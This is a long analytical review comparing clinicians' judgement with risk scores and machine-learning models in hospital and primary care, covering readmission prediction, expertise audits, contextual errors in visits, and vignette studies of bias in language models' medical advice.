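In the hospital, all three groups of clinicians ranked patients at least as well as LACE, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In Toronto, LACE separated patients by risk better than family doctors did. The patients it rated low, medium and high risk had readmission rates of 9%, 15% and 25%, compared with 12%, 14% and 21% for the doctors' groups. This is surprising because the doctors may have known their patients for years, and they named familiarity with the patient as one of the main influences on their ratings.

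The two results may differ because the doctors had different information. A senior physician who has treated someone for a week knows how the patient looks at discharge and which problems remain. The Toronto doctors had only a summary of the stay, and they didn't reliably hear about earlier emergency visits, which LACE counts. Patients with at least one such visit in the previous six months returned about twice as often as those with none (19% and 9%).

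The doctors' three-point scale also put them at a disadvantage. If LACE scores are sorted into three groups too, the AUC for LACE falls from 0.65 to about 0.63. The number of returning patients was also small. LACE put 13 of 31 in its high-risk group and the doctors put 9 of 29 in theirs, so only a few patients account for the gap. An AUC of 0.65 lies within every confidence interval in the table, so clinicians and LACE could be equally good in both places.

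The hospital clinicians were better at ranking patients by risk than at estimating that risk, and their percentages were much too high. The senior physicians' estimates averaged about 35%, but only 22% of patients returned. A programme that offered home visits to everyone above a 30% risk would send nurses to far too many people if it used the doctors' estimates without adjusting them.

Miller and colleagues report that LACE added information to residents' predictions but not to those of senior physicians or nurses, and suggest that such tools may help the inexperienced most. The evidence for this is thin because the effects were nearly identical in all three groups, although only the residents' was statistically significant. Each extra LACE point raised the odds of readmission by 10% after adjusting for residents' predictions, 8% for senior physicians' and 10% for nurses'.

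### Did social knowledge help the doctors?

At the teaching hospital, clinicians could flag a patient as having poor social support or poor access to care. Senior physicians flagged 52 patients this way, and Miller and colleagues found no raised risk of readmission among them. The physicians' medical and behavioural flags predicted readmission better. Patients they flagged as severely ill had about twice the odds of readmission, and those they flagged as poor at following treatment had 1.8 times the odds.

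With 52 patients and perhaps a dozen readmissions, the study could have missed a moderate effect of poor support. The doctors may also have acted on what they noticed. If a doctor arranges a visiting nurse for a patient who has nobody at home, the patient may stay well, and the doctor's worry is then counted as a mistake.

In Toronto, both the family doctors and LACE put a larger share of lower-income patients in the high-risk group, yet 14% of the lower-income patients were readmitted, compared with 17% of the others. Only nine lower-income patients were readmitted, which is too few to conclude that lower income protects against readmission. But the doctors were well placed to show that knowing a patient's circumstances improves prediction, and the study gives no sign that it did.

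### Stronger opponents

Matching LACE is a modest achievement, because the index has only four inputs and its AUC at the teaching hospital was 0.62. In *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, Sharma, Thompson and colleagues (2025) note that such traditional models may also miss interactions, such as when a long stay indicates a different readmission risk for a young patient than for an old one.

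Machine learning has improved readmission prediction only slightly. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which machine learning raised the AUC by an average of 0.03. The paper also reports AUCs of 0.60 to 0.63 in studies of general populations, though some models for specific high-risk groups reached 0.88. Doctors and models may both be near the limit of what anyone could predict at discharge, because readmission depends so much on what happens afterward.

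Clinicians have been compared with a much better model in the emergency department, where the task was to predict which arriving patients the hospital would admit. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) collected yes-or-no predictions from 574 triage nurses for 46,912 visits to Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York. The model was trained on 1.8 million earlier visits and had an AUC of 0.894. It identified 71% of the patients who were admitted, compared with 65% for the nurses, and had fewer false alarms. In every 1,000 visits, the model identified about 12 more of the roughly 195 admissions.

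The overall accuracy figures are less informative. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time, but about four in five patients went home, so a nurse who predicted that every patient would go home would have been right about 80% of the time. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, 2025) found 85.8% accuracy at a community hospital, but this doesn't show that its nurses were better than those in New York, because accuracy also depends on the share of patients admitted.

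When Nover and colleagues combined the nurses' answers with the model's by a simple vote, accuracy was 86.2%, slightly below the model's own 86.7%. Their conclusion that the nurses added nothing goes too far, because the model's inputs already included much of the nurses' judgement. They included the urgency level from triage, which was one of the three strongest predictors, and the text of the triage notes. The study therefore compared a nurse's one-word answer with a model that used the patient's history and the nurse's own observations.

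A vote also gives a nurse's guess the same weight as a prediction she is sure of. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues, in which triage nurses did worse than a scoring tool overall but better when they felt very sure. In those cases the nurses may have known something important that the tool left out, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. A rule that let only confident nurses overrule the model might have given a different result.

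Doctors decide whom to admit partly by habit and partly by how many beds are free, so predicting admissions well is different from predicting who is ill. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* presents the model as a way to plan beds hours earlier, which is a sensible use for such a forecast.

*Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (April 2026) compared clinicians with a model at predicting which very small newborns would fail to grow properly. The clinicians' median score was 52 out of 100 and their best was 60, while the model scored 79. A mark out of 100 suggests that the clinicians judged written cases. If so, the study tested how well they combined data, which is the task Meehl expected clinicians to do worse at.

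### A test for what the doctor knows and the data lack

A doctor can be less accurate than a model and still know something it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with a simple equation:

Y = X + U + noise

Suppose a doctor and an algorithm both predict a patient's outcome from recorded information, but the doctor can also see a factor that isn't recorded. The algorithm uses the recorded information precisely. The doctor registers only whether the recorded information and the extra factor are each high or low, and is inconsistent from day to day. The algorithm can then be more accurate than the doctor, even though the doctor's opinion contains information about the extra factor that no algorithm could get from the record.

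To detect such information without measuring U, Alur and colleagues look at patients who are indistinguishable to the algorithm:

1. Pair up patients who have identical values for every variable in the recorded data.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' decisions, so that each patient gets the decision meant for the other.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the shuffled data.
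4. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times, and compare the results with the number of wrong decisions the doctors really made.

If the doctors used only the recorded data, swapping their decisions for the two patients in a pair should remove errors about as often as it adds them, because the patients are interchangeable. In statistical terms, the doctor's decision and the outcome are then independent given the recorded data. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the doctors must have distinguished between patients whom any algorithm restricted to those data would have to treat alike.

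Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding from the stomach or bowel, where doctors had to decide whom to admit. About 42% of the patients turned out to need hospital care, meaning they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or had to return after going home. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts about the patient, including haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. Guidelines class patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home.

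| Rule | Share of patients admitted | Of those who needed hospital, admitted | Of those who didn't, sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The doctors made a smaller share of correct decisions than the score did, but they easily passed the matched-pairs test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair changed the number of errors in 44. In 42 of those pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other one home, so the swap increased errors. In the other two, it reduced them. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

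In the other 956 pairs, the swap made no difference because the doctors had treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. The doctors did have extra knowledge, but it changed the result for a small minority of patients.

The study's definition of the outcome may have made the doctors' predictions look slightly more accurate than they were. A patient on the ward can get an urgent procedure, while a patient at home counts as needing one only if he dies or returns. Alur and colleagues say that separate specialists decided on the procedures, which reduces the problem, but their method still assumes that the doctor's decision doesn't affect the outcome.

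### What the extra information was

"No algorithm" in this test means no algorithm that uses only the same nine facts. Alur and colleagues give blood thinners as an example of what a doctor might add. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, and the Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves them out. A model with the patient's full medication list could account for them without the doctor. But the list may be empty for a patient who has had little contact with health services, and the doctor can find out about blood thinners by asking.

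So the doctors could have passed the test without knowing anything about housing, money or family. The result supports the claim that clinicians see things the score omits, but it isn't evidence that those things are social or that social information would have helped.

A study of chest X-rays is stronger evidence for this, because the radiologists had no facts that the algorithms lacked. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 X-rays. On average the radiologists were no better. But all eight algorithms marked the same 148 images, nearly 30% of the total, as showing a collapse. The three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the healthy lungs in those images, and the algorithms cleared none. The radiologists also missed between 7% and 27% of the real cases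 there.

The radiologists and the algorithms in that comparison worked from the same images, so the radiologists' advantage came from how they read them. Some of it may also have come from how the answers were marked, since the "correct" answer was the majority opinion of five other radiologists. The result is useful because a hospital could identify these patients beforehand by looking for images on which the algorithms agree, and send only those to a human.

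In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) used 1.5 million pager messages between clinicians about patients at Vanderbilt University's hospital to train a model to predict a cardiac arrest, an emergency transfer to intensive care or an urgent call for help. They removed messages from the last three hours before each event so that the model couldn't succeed just by detecting calls for the emergency team.

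For events in the next 12 hours, the messages alone had an AUC of 0.72, and the hospital's existing early-warning score, which uses measurements from the record, had an AUC of 0.77. Together they reached 0.80, and the share of events detected rose from 17% to 25%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the combined model made predictions only when new messages had arrived, and staff send more messages about patients they are worried about. Still, the result fits Alur and colleagues' equation, which predicts that a weaker source can improve a stronger one.

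Arvelo and colleagues think the messages contain bedside observations that reach the record late or never. They cite earlier research that lists agitation, confusion, difficulty speaking and uncontrolled pain among the signs that nurses notice. All of these can be observed at the bedside, and none is about the patient's life outside the hospital.

### When to hand the decision to the doctor

It is easier to show that doctors know something a model misses than to use that knowledge selectively. In a second analysis of the bleeding patients, Alur, Laine and colleagues (*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2024) sorted patients into seven groups within which a simple decision tree could no longer separate high risk from low. The doctors' decisions still carried information about risk within these groups. But adding them to the predictions reduced the average squared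 error only from 0.144 to 0.136 in a test on 724 patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

They then tried policies that treat each group differently. One policy let the algorithm decide for six groups and left only the seventh, where the doctors seemed to add most, to human judgement. This automated 86% of decisions. Among patients who didn't need hospital care, the share admitted fell from 77% to 54%. Among those who did need it, 97.4% were admitted, a slightly lower share than when doctors decided alone.

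If 42% of patients need hospital care and doctors alone would catch 99.7% of them, this policy avoids about 136 unnecessary admissions per 1,000 patients but wrongly sends home about 10 more people who are bleeding dangerously. It is an improvement only if wrongly sending someone home is less than 14 times as bad as admitting someone unnecessarily. Guidelines imply that the harm is greater than that, since they recommend a rule that catches at least 99% of patients who need hospital care. Alur and colleagues agree that the policy may be unsuitable in practice.

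This also changes how to interpret the doctors' poor results in the earlier table. They admitted 86% of patients because they were trying very hard not to send home anyone who would then die. If every error counts equally, that caution looks like bad prediction.

### When doctors give a striking fact too much weight

Clinicians can know more about a patient than a model does and still not use that knowledge well. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), studied how emergency doctors choose whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk, then looked at what happened to patients when the doctors and the model disagreed. If the doctors had been acting on better information that the model lacked, the patients they chose not to test should have done well despite their high predicted risk.

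Many of those patients went on to have serious heart problems or died. The doctors also tested many low-risk patients who gained nothing from it. Financial incentives can't easily explain both mistakes, because an incentive to test more should lead to fewer missed cases. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that the doctors used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to salient features that fit the stereotype of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

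Their finding is compatible with the bleeding study. Doctors can have information that a score leaves out and still misjudge the information it includes. But the finding is a reason for caution about expecting social knowledge to correct a model's errors, because hardship can stand out strongly. A doctor who notices that a confused man has slept outdoors may rightly consider untreated illness, or may blame the confusion on alcohol and miss a stroke.

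Clinicians can also overlook facts that are on file. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million emergency visits at Kaiser Permanente, where staff sort arriving patients with a standard five-level index. Staff assigned the wrong level in 32% of visits. Most of these errors gave patients too high a priority, but 3.3% of patients got too low a priority. That happened about 19% more often to Black patients than to White patients, and 37% more often to people who had recently been in intensive care.

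The problem may lie partly in the index and partly in how people use it. Either way, a formula with access to the record would count a recent stay in intensive care every time.

### The case for the clinician in the room

On average, doctors don't forecast better than formulas when both have the same data. Clinical judgement can still be defended because the data are never quite the same. A model uses the medication list as recorded, while a doctor can ask what the patient took that morning. If the list is wrong, the model gives the probability for a patient on different medicines. The doctor can also follow up unexpected answers, and no dataset contains all the ones that might matter.

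Prediction studies also tend to undervalue what clinicians do with a correct hunch. A physician who foresees a readmission, for example, may prevent it by arranging a nurse. The patients for whom the doctor's knowledge matters may be few but still important. In the bleeding study, the doctor's knowledge determined who got a hospital bed in 42 pairs.

A doctor with a strong impression of a patient can't tell whether they have noticed a good reason to override the score or are giving too much weight to a symptom such as chest pain. A hospital can find out by asking clinicians to record their reason and level of confidence each time they override the score, then checking a year later which reasons predicted outcomes. Doctors would learn, for example, whether having no one at home raises a patient's risk of readmission. If it does, the hospital could add it to the model, which would give it the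 same weight on every shift.

Such a system can use only what clinicians have found out. A doctor who sends a patient home without asking who will be there has no more information about that than the record contains.

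## Whether clinicians notice and use what they could know

A man with diabetes came to a US veterans' clinic with a haemoglobin A1c (long-term blood sugar) of 9.1%, up from 7.2%. The standard response is more medication. His doctor asked what had changed, and the man said someone had twice stolen his medicines from the entryway of his apartment. The doctor had the next supply sent to the clinic's own pharmacy, and four months later his A1c was 7.4%.

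A risk model would have correctly identified a higher risk here, because a reading of 9.1% means a higher risk whatever its cause. But a doctor who knew only the reading would probably have prescribed a larger dose, which could also have been stolen. That plan would have been a contextual error because it missed a contextual factor, the thefts.

Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, use this case to illustrate four steps. The doctor notices a clue (the rise in blood sugar), asks about it, learns the contextual factor, and adjusts the plan to fit it. Care can go wrong at any step. Another patient, whose reading had risen from 6.8% to 8.3%, volunteered that a knee injury had stopped him playing basketball. The clinician examined the knee and prescribed a painkiller but didn't discuss other ways to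 exercise. Five months later the reading was 8.7%.

The medical record rarely reveals when a doctor has overlooked a patient's circumstances. If a doctor raises the insulin dose of a patient who can't afford insulin, the note will show a response to poor blood sugar control, which looks like good care. It won't mention money, because nobody asked. Researchers have to listen to the visit to find these errors.

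### Actors with a hidden problem

Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois Chicago, and his colleagues sent actors posing as patients to 111 primary care doctors between 2007 and 2009. The doctors had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. The actors made 399 visits, according to *Patients' life circumstances an important factor in care* (Moyer, 2010).

In UIC's podcast *Physicians Perform Poorly When Patients Need Special Care*, Weiner describes one of the four scripts, in which a patient with poorly controlled asthma mentions that life has been tough since he lost his job. In the simple version, if the doctor asks about his insurance, the actor says his wife's plan covers him, and the right response is stronger medication. In the socially complicated version, he says he can't afford the drug and takes it every other day, so the doctor should switch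 him to a cheaper drug or help him pay. A third version has a medical complication instead, and a fourth has both.

| Version of the case | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| Simple | 73% |
| Medical complication | 38% |
| Social complication | 22% |
| Both | 9% |

Doctors asked about 51% of the social clues and 63% of the medical ones, but failing to ask explains only part of the drop. If doctors had otherwise done as well as in the simple version, about 37% of the socially complicated visits (0.51 × 73%) and 46% of the medically complicated ones (0.63 × 73%) would have ended with the right plan. The actual figures were 22% and 38%, so doctors also seem to have been worse at acting on social answers than on medical ones.

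The 22% is not an estimate of how well doctors do in ordinary practice, because there were only four scripts and every complicated visit contained a trap. In the simple version, a doctor who ignored the remark about the job would still have prescribed correctly and so would have looked attentive.

Weiner says that doctors who spent longer with the patient were no more likely to get the socially complicated cases right, and he suspects the problem is their training. According to *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, doctors who overlooked the social clues were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 a visit.

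### Which clues doctors ask about

In a later study, *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013), 774 real patients of 139 residents at two veterans' clinics carried hidden recorders into their appointments. Trained coders searched the patients' records and the recordings for clues that something in the patient's life might be interfering with care. They found 548 clues, and the residents asked about 32% of them.

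| Clue | Number | Resident asked about it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled prescriptions | 74 | 47% |
| Poorly controlled diabetes | 68 | 44% |
| High blood pressure | 54 | 41% |
| Missed appointments | 124 | 17% |
| Missed tests | 81 | 9% |
| Repeated emergency or urgent care visits | 33 | 6% |

Residents asked about more than 40% of the clues from prescriptions, blood sugar and blood pressure, but far less often about how patients used the health service. They asked about two of the 33 patterns of repeated visits, all of which a model that included such visits would have counted. A model can use missed appointments and emergency visits as proxies for hardship. Relying on the clinician means assuming that a doctor will see the emergency visits and find out about a cause such as eviction.

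More experienced clinicians may ask more often than residents do. In the programme that Weiner and colleagues reported in 2020, 666 clinicians at six veterans' medical centres asked about 55% of the clues in 4,496 recorded visits.

### Feedback from 4,496 recordings

That programme was meant to improve clinicians' attention to patients' lives by telling them what the recordings contained. About once a month, a colleague led a discussion of anonymised cases at a meeting the clinicians already attended, and everyone received a case by email each week. A more intensive version also included nurses and pharmacists, and clinicians learned whether the patients in the cases had improved.

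Before the feedback, clinicians took account of 67% of contextual factors in their plans. Afterwards, they took account of 72%.

Both figures are too favourable, because the coders could count a factor only if someone mentioned it during the visit. Clinicians never asked about 3,092 of the clues. When they did ask about a clue, they found a contextual factor 57% of the time. If factors were just as common behind the clues they didn't ask about, there were about 1,780 of those factors, and patients volunteered only 821. Including the roughly 950 that nobody mentioned lowers the share of factors that clinicians dealt with over the whole programme from 71% to about 54%. The true share may be higher than 54% if clinicians tended to ask about the clues most likely to reveal a factor.

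Weiner and colleagues also estimate that the programme prevented 987 hospital admissions and saved $25.2 million, at a cost of about $337,000. Such a large effect is hard to believe when the programme led clinicians to adapt the care plan to one more contextual factor in 20, especially as emergency visits didn't fall. The estimate is based on admissions among all the participating clinicians' patients. The analysis adjusted for hospital and patient characteristics but apparently not for calendar time, so anything else that reduced admissions over those two years could have added to the estimated savings.

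### A trial of showing clinicians the information

If doctors miss clues because they don't look for them, software could show them the clues. Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, tested this in a randomised trial at two academic health centres in Chicago. The trial covered 452 visits to 39 clinicians, nearly all physicians.

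Before the visit, every patient answered seven questions about difficulties such as taking medicines, getting to appointments or obtaining equipment. Nearly all had help from a research assistant. The team then randomly assigned 177 visits to the new software and 275 to usual care. With the software, a box in the clinician's notes listed the problems the patient had reported, along with clues from the record such as missed appointments, repeated emergency visits and no insurance to bill. For some problems, the software also interrupted the clinician with an alert that suggested non-medical help or flagged a plan that seemed wrong for the patient.

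Patients in both groups carried recorders. Coders, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, judged whether the clinician had asked about each clue and adapted the plan to each contextual factor. About six months later, they checked the patient's record to see whether the original problem had improved, for example whether blood pressure had come down.

| Result | Usual care | With software | Adjusted odds ratio |
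|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician asked about the clue | 50.2% | 59.4% | 2.12 |
| Plan took account of the factor | 50.1% | 57.7% | 2.67 |
| Problem improved (primary outcome) | 48.5% | 42.6% | 0.96 |

The software made clinicians somewhat more likely to ask and to adapt their plans. Both differences were statistically significant, but the software did not improve the primary outcome.

The researchers adjusted the odds ratio of 0.96 for whether the clinician had adapted the plan. The software was supposed to help patients mainly by improving plans, and this adjustment removes that effect. If the software helped only in this way, the ratio would be close to 1 however much good it did. The unadjusted percentages are a better guide to the total effect, and they show no benefit either. Fewer problems improved with the software, although the difference could be due to chance.

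The trial was also far too small to detect a realistic benefit. In the veterans' programme, 73% of problems improved after clinicians adapted the plan, compared with 46% when they didn't. The software increased the share of adapted plans by only about 8 percentage points. Even if adapting the plans caused the whole 27-point gap, the software would have raised the share of problems that improved by only about 2 points (0.08 × 27). A trial would need roughly 10,000 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. This one had 509 and 383, because the team had chosen its size to detect a change in what clinicians did.

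The questionnaire may have narrowed the difference between the groups, since answering it could have prompted patients in usual care to raise their problems on their own. The trial is good evidence that a display can change clinicians' behaviour a little, but it is still unclear whether patients are better off as a result.

### Why better outcomes after adapted plans prove less

Across both groups of the trial, problems had about twice the odds of improving if the clinician had adapted the plan (adjusted odds ratio 2.13). The 2013 study found a similar pattern, with improvement in 71% of cases after an adapted plan and 46% otherwise. Three studies have found much the same result, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

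But although the team randomly assigned the software, clinicians chose which plans to adapt, and they may have done so more often for problems that were going to improve anyway. Weiner and colleagues point out that some problems, such as misunderstanding how to use an inhaler, need only a few minutes of guidance, while a patient without transport may need help that only some clinics can provide.

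Suppose doctors come across 100 problems. Fifty are easy, and 80% of these improve whatever the doctor does, because a pharmacist or a relative sorts them out. The other 50 are hard, and only 30% of these improve. The doctors adapt their plans for 40 of the easy problems and 15 of the hard ones. The adapted plans make no difference in this example, but 66% of problems improve after an adapted plan and 41% improve without one. That 25-point gap is as large as the one in the 2013 study.

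Patients could differ in the same way. Someone who tells the doctor about a money problem may already be trying to solve it. The coders judged outcomes without knowing whether the plan had been adapted, which kept them from favouring adapted plans but didn't make the two groups of patients alike. The trial's analysis allowed for differences between clinics, clinicians and patients, but not for how hard each problem was to fix.

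Still, at least some of the association is probably causal, since sending medicines to a place where thieves can't reach them could very plausibly lower blood sugar. These studies can't establish how large the effect is.

### How often social information changes a decision

*Patient-Reported Social Risks and Clinician Decision Making* (Bunce, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 38 clinicians at 21 US community health centres, which mostly serve people on low incomes. For three weeks, the clinicians were prompted to answer a few questions about two of their visits each day. They said the patient's social and economic conditions had influenced care in 212 of the 610 visits they reported on (35%), compared with 90% for clinical facts and 74% for the patient's preferences.

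The clinicians reported several sources for what they knew. In 76% of the 212 visits they had learned it from talking to the patient that day, in 64% they already knew it, and in 46% they had seen it in the health record. Only 40% of these patients had coded answers to social screening questions on file, so a model that used only structured data would probably have missed much of what the clinicians used.

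Coded answers may still prompt clinicians to use social information. Clinicians did so in 51% of visits when the record contained screening answers, compared with 29% when it didn't. Staff may also have been more likely to screen patients who were obviously struggling.

The figure of 35% is probably higher than in most practices. The clinics belonged to a programme that promoted social screening, and the researchers picked the clinicians whose patients had the most screening on file. In 26 of the 212 visits, the clinician then said that social information had influenced neither the clinical decisions nor any other care. If those visits are not counted, the figure falls to 30%. The figure could also be too low, because clinicians who said social conditions had played no part got no further questions, which may have tempted the busiest to give that answer.

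Clinicians who described what they had changed most often mentioned referring the patient to free or cheap tests and medicines. Some rearranged follow-up appointments or chose a drug the patient could afford, and one called a landlord about a patient's living conditions. Two wrote that they couldn't help because the clinic lacked the resources.

Recordings from three public clinics in New York suggest that clinicians respond best to problems they can fix with a prescription. *Health-Related Social Needs Discussions in Primary Care Encounters in Safety-Net Clinics* (De Leon, Panganamamula and Schoenthaler, 2025) reports on 97 visits from 2011 to 2015. Money trouble came up in 34 of them, food in 11 and housing in 10. Clinicians switched to cheaper options or wrote letters of medical necessity when patients couldn't afford their treatment, but offered no counselling or referral for housing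 problems, although one patient received application forms after asking for them.

Nearly a quarter of these patients had incomes below $10,000 a year, so housing problems were probably more common than ten visits in 97 would suggest. The recordings were made before the recent push for routine screening, so clinicians may ask more often now.

### What hospital specialists remember

Most of this research comes from American primary care. For *On paper it was a surgical success*, Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 specialists in Dutch hospitals about cases in which they had taken, or failed to take, a patient's circumstances into account.

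One surgeon described an older man with a complicated fracture of the elbow and upper arm. A colleague had advised against an operation because the man had several other illnesses and the bone would probably heal by itself. Then the surgeon saw the man come in with a cane and learned that his other hand didn't work. Because he relied on the broken arm, the surgeon went back over the risks with him and asked whether an operation might be worth it.

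A geriatrician recalled a man in his seventies who was about to have aortic surgery. Her team checked whether he was physically strong enough but overlooked his psychiatric drugs and an earlier psychiatric admission. He survived complications and six weeks in intensive care, but became depressed and was still in a psychiatric hospital six months later. Nobody can know whether a different plan would have prevented this. A full medical record should contain the facts the team missed, so a model based on that record might have used information the doctors overlooked.

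The specialists described 25 cases in which they had used a patient's circumstances and nine in which they had missed them. These counts don't measure how often each happens, because doctors can't recall a problem they never discovered. None of the 25 successful cases depended on money, access to care or social support, although some specialists mentioned such hardship in general terms. When the specialists explained why context mattered for medical decisions, 11 of their 45 examples were really about what the patient wanted, such as not being resuscitated.

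Knowing a patient for years can also discourage doctors from asking. One specialist had long treated a woman with metastatic breast cancer who had accepted every treatment. Later she kept postponing her chemotherapy, saying she wasn't well enough. When a case manager suggested meeting in person, she admitted she didn't want any more. The doctor realised they had never asked her directly.

### What a conversation supplies

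A coded field can record that a patient has no car, but not whether that matters for the treatment decision at hand. In *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information*, Weir, Staggers and colleagues (2015) interviewed 17 staff at a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City, most of them social workers and nurse practitioners. The paper gives the example of a patient who can't drive, which may be irrelevant to the choice of a blood pressure drug but important for warfarin, a blood thinner that requires frequent laboratory tests.

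The staff also wanted to know when a fact had been true, whether things were getting worse, and who had reported it. According to one chart, the patient crawled to the mailbox every day. That detail shows the help he needs much more clearly than a code for poor mobility, but it was in the free-text notes, where the staff found such details hard to retrieve. One staff member said that searching the notes for signs of whether a patient could care for himself was so exhausting that "I just don't do it."

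In conversation, a clinician can follow up an answer that doesn't quite make sense. In one of the New York recordings, a woman said she had to finish her remaining inhaler supply before getting more. The doctor asked whether that was her idea or the pharmacy's. "No, that's what my pocketbook told me," she replied. The doctor then suggested taking two puffs at a time instead of one, which would give the same dose. A questionnaire might have recorded that she was short of money, but the doctor had to ask a follow-up question to learn that this was affecting when she got more of this medicine.

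Clinicians also seem to take more notice of what patients say aloud than of what they tick on a questionnaire. In the Chicago trial, the odds that a clinician asked about a clue were far lower if the patient had ticked it than if the patient had mentioned it (odds ratio 0.15). Factors that patients volunteered were much more likely to affect the plan, while ticking a factor made no significant difference. Recording more factors on forms may therefore improve a model's predictions without improving the patient's care much.

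A conversation with a patient can lead to a very specific action. Vanjani, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Determinants of Health*, describe a doctor in Providence, Rhode Island, who had planned to discuss a patient's haemoglobin A1c of 10.2%. The patient told her that his mother was dying and that he would then lose their home, because the building was for elderly and disabled people. The doctor asked whether he wanted to stay, and when he said yes, she signed a federal form certifying him as disabled for housing purposes, which took less than three minutes. The building's managers accepted it. A few days later he called the clinic to book an appointment about his blood sugar.

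The doctor could have learned from a code for unstable housing that the patient was in difficulty, but not that this form would solve the problem. The story doesn't show that his diabetes improved, and few housing problems can be fixed so quickly.

Weiner estimates that contextual errors occur in about 15% of medical encounters and that clinicians leave contextual factors unaddressed about half the time. Often they don't ask about them. *Do patients want clinicians to ask about social needs* reports a patient survey in which 11 of 56 people with housing problems, ranging from pests and broken heating to homelessness, said someone at a clinic had asked them about housing in the past year.

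## Experiments that give language models social details

A risk calculator can use a patient's housing situation only if someone has entered it as a code. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can take in a sentence such as "he has been sleeping in his car since March" directly from the notes or the patient. These models are already good at finding some social facts in notes, especially homelessness. They don't necessarily use those facts sensibly, and researchers have mostly used written cases to test whether they do.

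### Changing one detail

In a vignette experiment, researchers write a short case, such as a 50-year-old man with two hours of chest pain, and ask a model what to do. They then add one social detail, for example that the man is homeless, keep the clinical facts the same, and ask again. Among real patients, homeless people are often sicker, so a doctor who treats them differently may be responding to their illness. In the experiment, only the added detail differs, so it must have caused any consistent change in the advice.

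Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest experiment of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients.

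UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that language models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health evaluation for patients labelled as homeless, Black or LGBTQIA+, even when there was no clinical reason to. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the models tested.

Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with stomach and bowel complaints. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases, each in 34 versions. They asked the models whether the patient had a functional bowel disease and whether the patient needed more tests, an endoscopy or a mental health referral. The patient's background affected the answers about mental health referrals most often. The odds of a referral, compared with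 a version that gave no background, were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients, 1.48 times for unemployed patients and 1.63 times for Black homeless patients. If a model referred 20% of patients with no stated background, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to about 27%.

A language model wrote these 100 cases, and two gastroenterologists checked them. Real notes are longer and messier, so a single phrase might have less influence in them.

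### When the advice should change

In these experiments, a change in the advice counts as a fault, but the main argument for collecting social data is that it should change some decisions. In the invented clinic, patients with unstable housing have three times the risk of the others. A model that used housing data would therefore give different risks to two patients with the same blood pressure if only one had stable housing. A vignette experiment would count that difference as bias, and would find no bias in a model that left housing out.

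Suppose two men arrive at an emergency department with equally bad pneumonia, and only one has a home. A doctor might send that man home with tablets and find a bed for the other, who has nowhere to rest or keep his medicine. This difference in treatment is justified because housing affects whether the tablets can work. It would be unjustified to make the homeless man wait longer to be seen, since his pneumonia is just as dangerous.

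The difference in scans looks unjustified too. Poorer patients are sicker on average, so a model that adjusted for risk would recommend scans for them more often, but Omar's models recommended them less often. Some patients may decline a scan because of the cost, but they can't make that choice unless someone offers them the scan.

The mental health referrals are harder to judge. Homeless people have high rates of mental illness, so it could be reasonable to offer more of them an assessment. Alternatively, the models may have been too quick to blame physical symptoms on the patient's state of mind. An odds ratio can't distinguish these explanations, but UCSF reports that the shifts in Omar's study didn't match what doctors would recommend, which is evidence against the first.

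An experiment needs a right answer for each version of the case to separate justified changes from unjustified ones. Weiner's asthma script had a right answer for each version because the correct plan depended on whether the patient could afford his drug. Researchers could give the same script to a language model.

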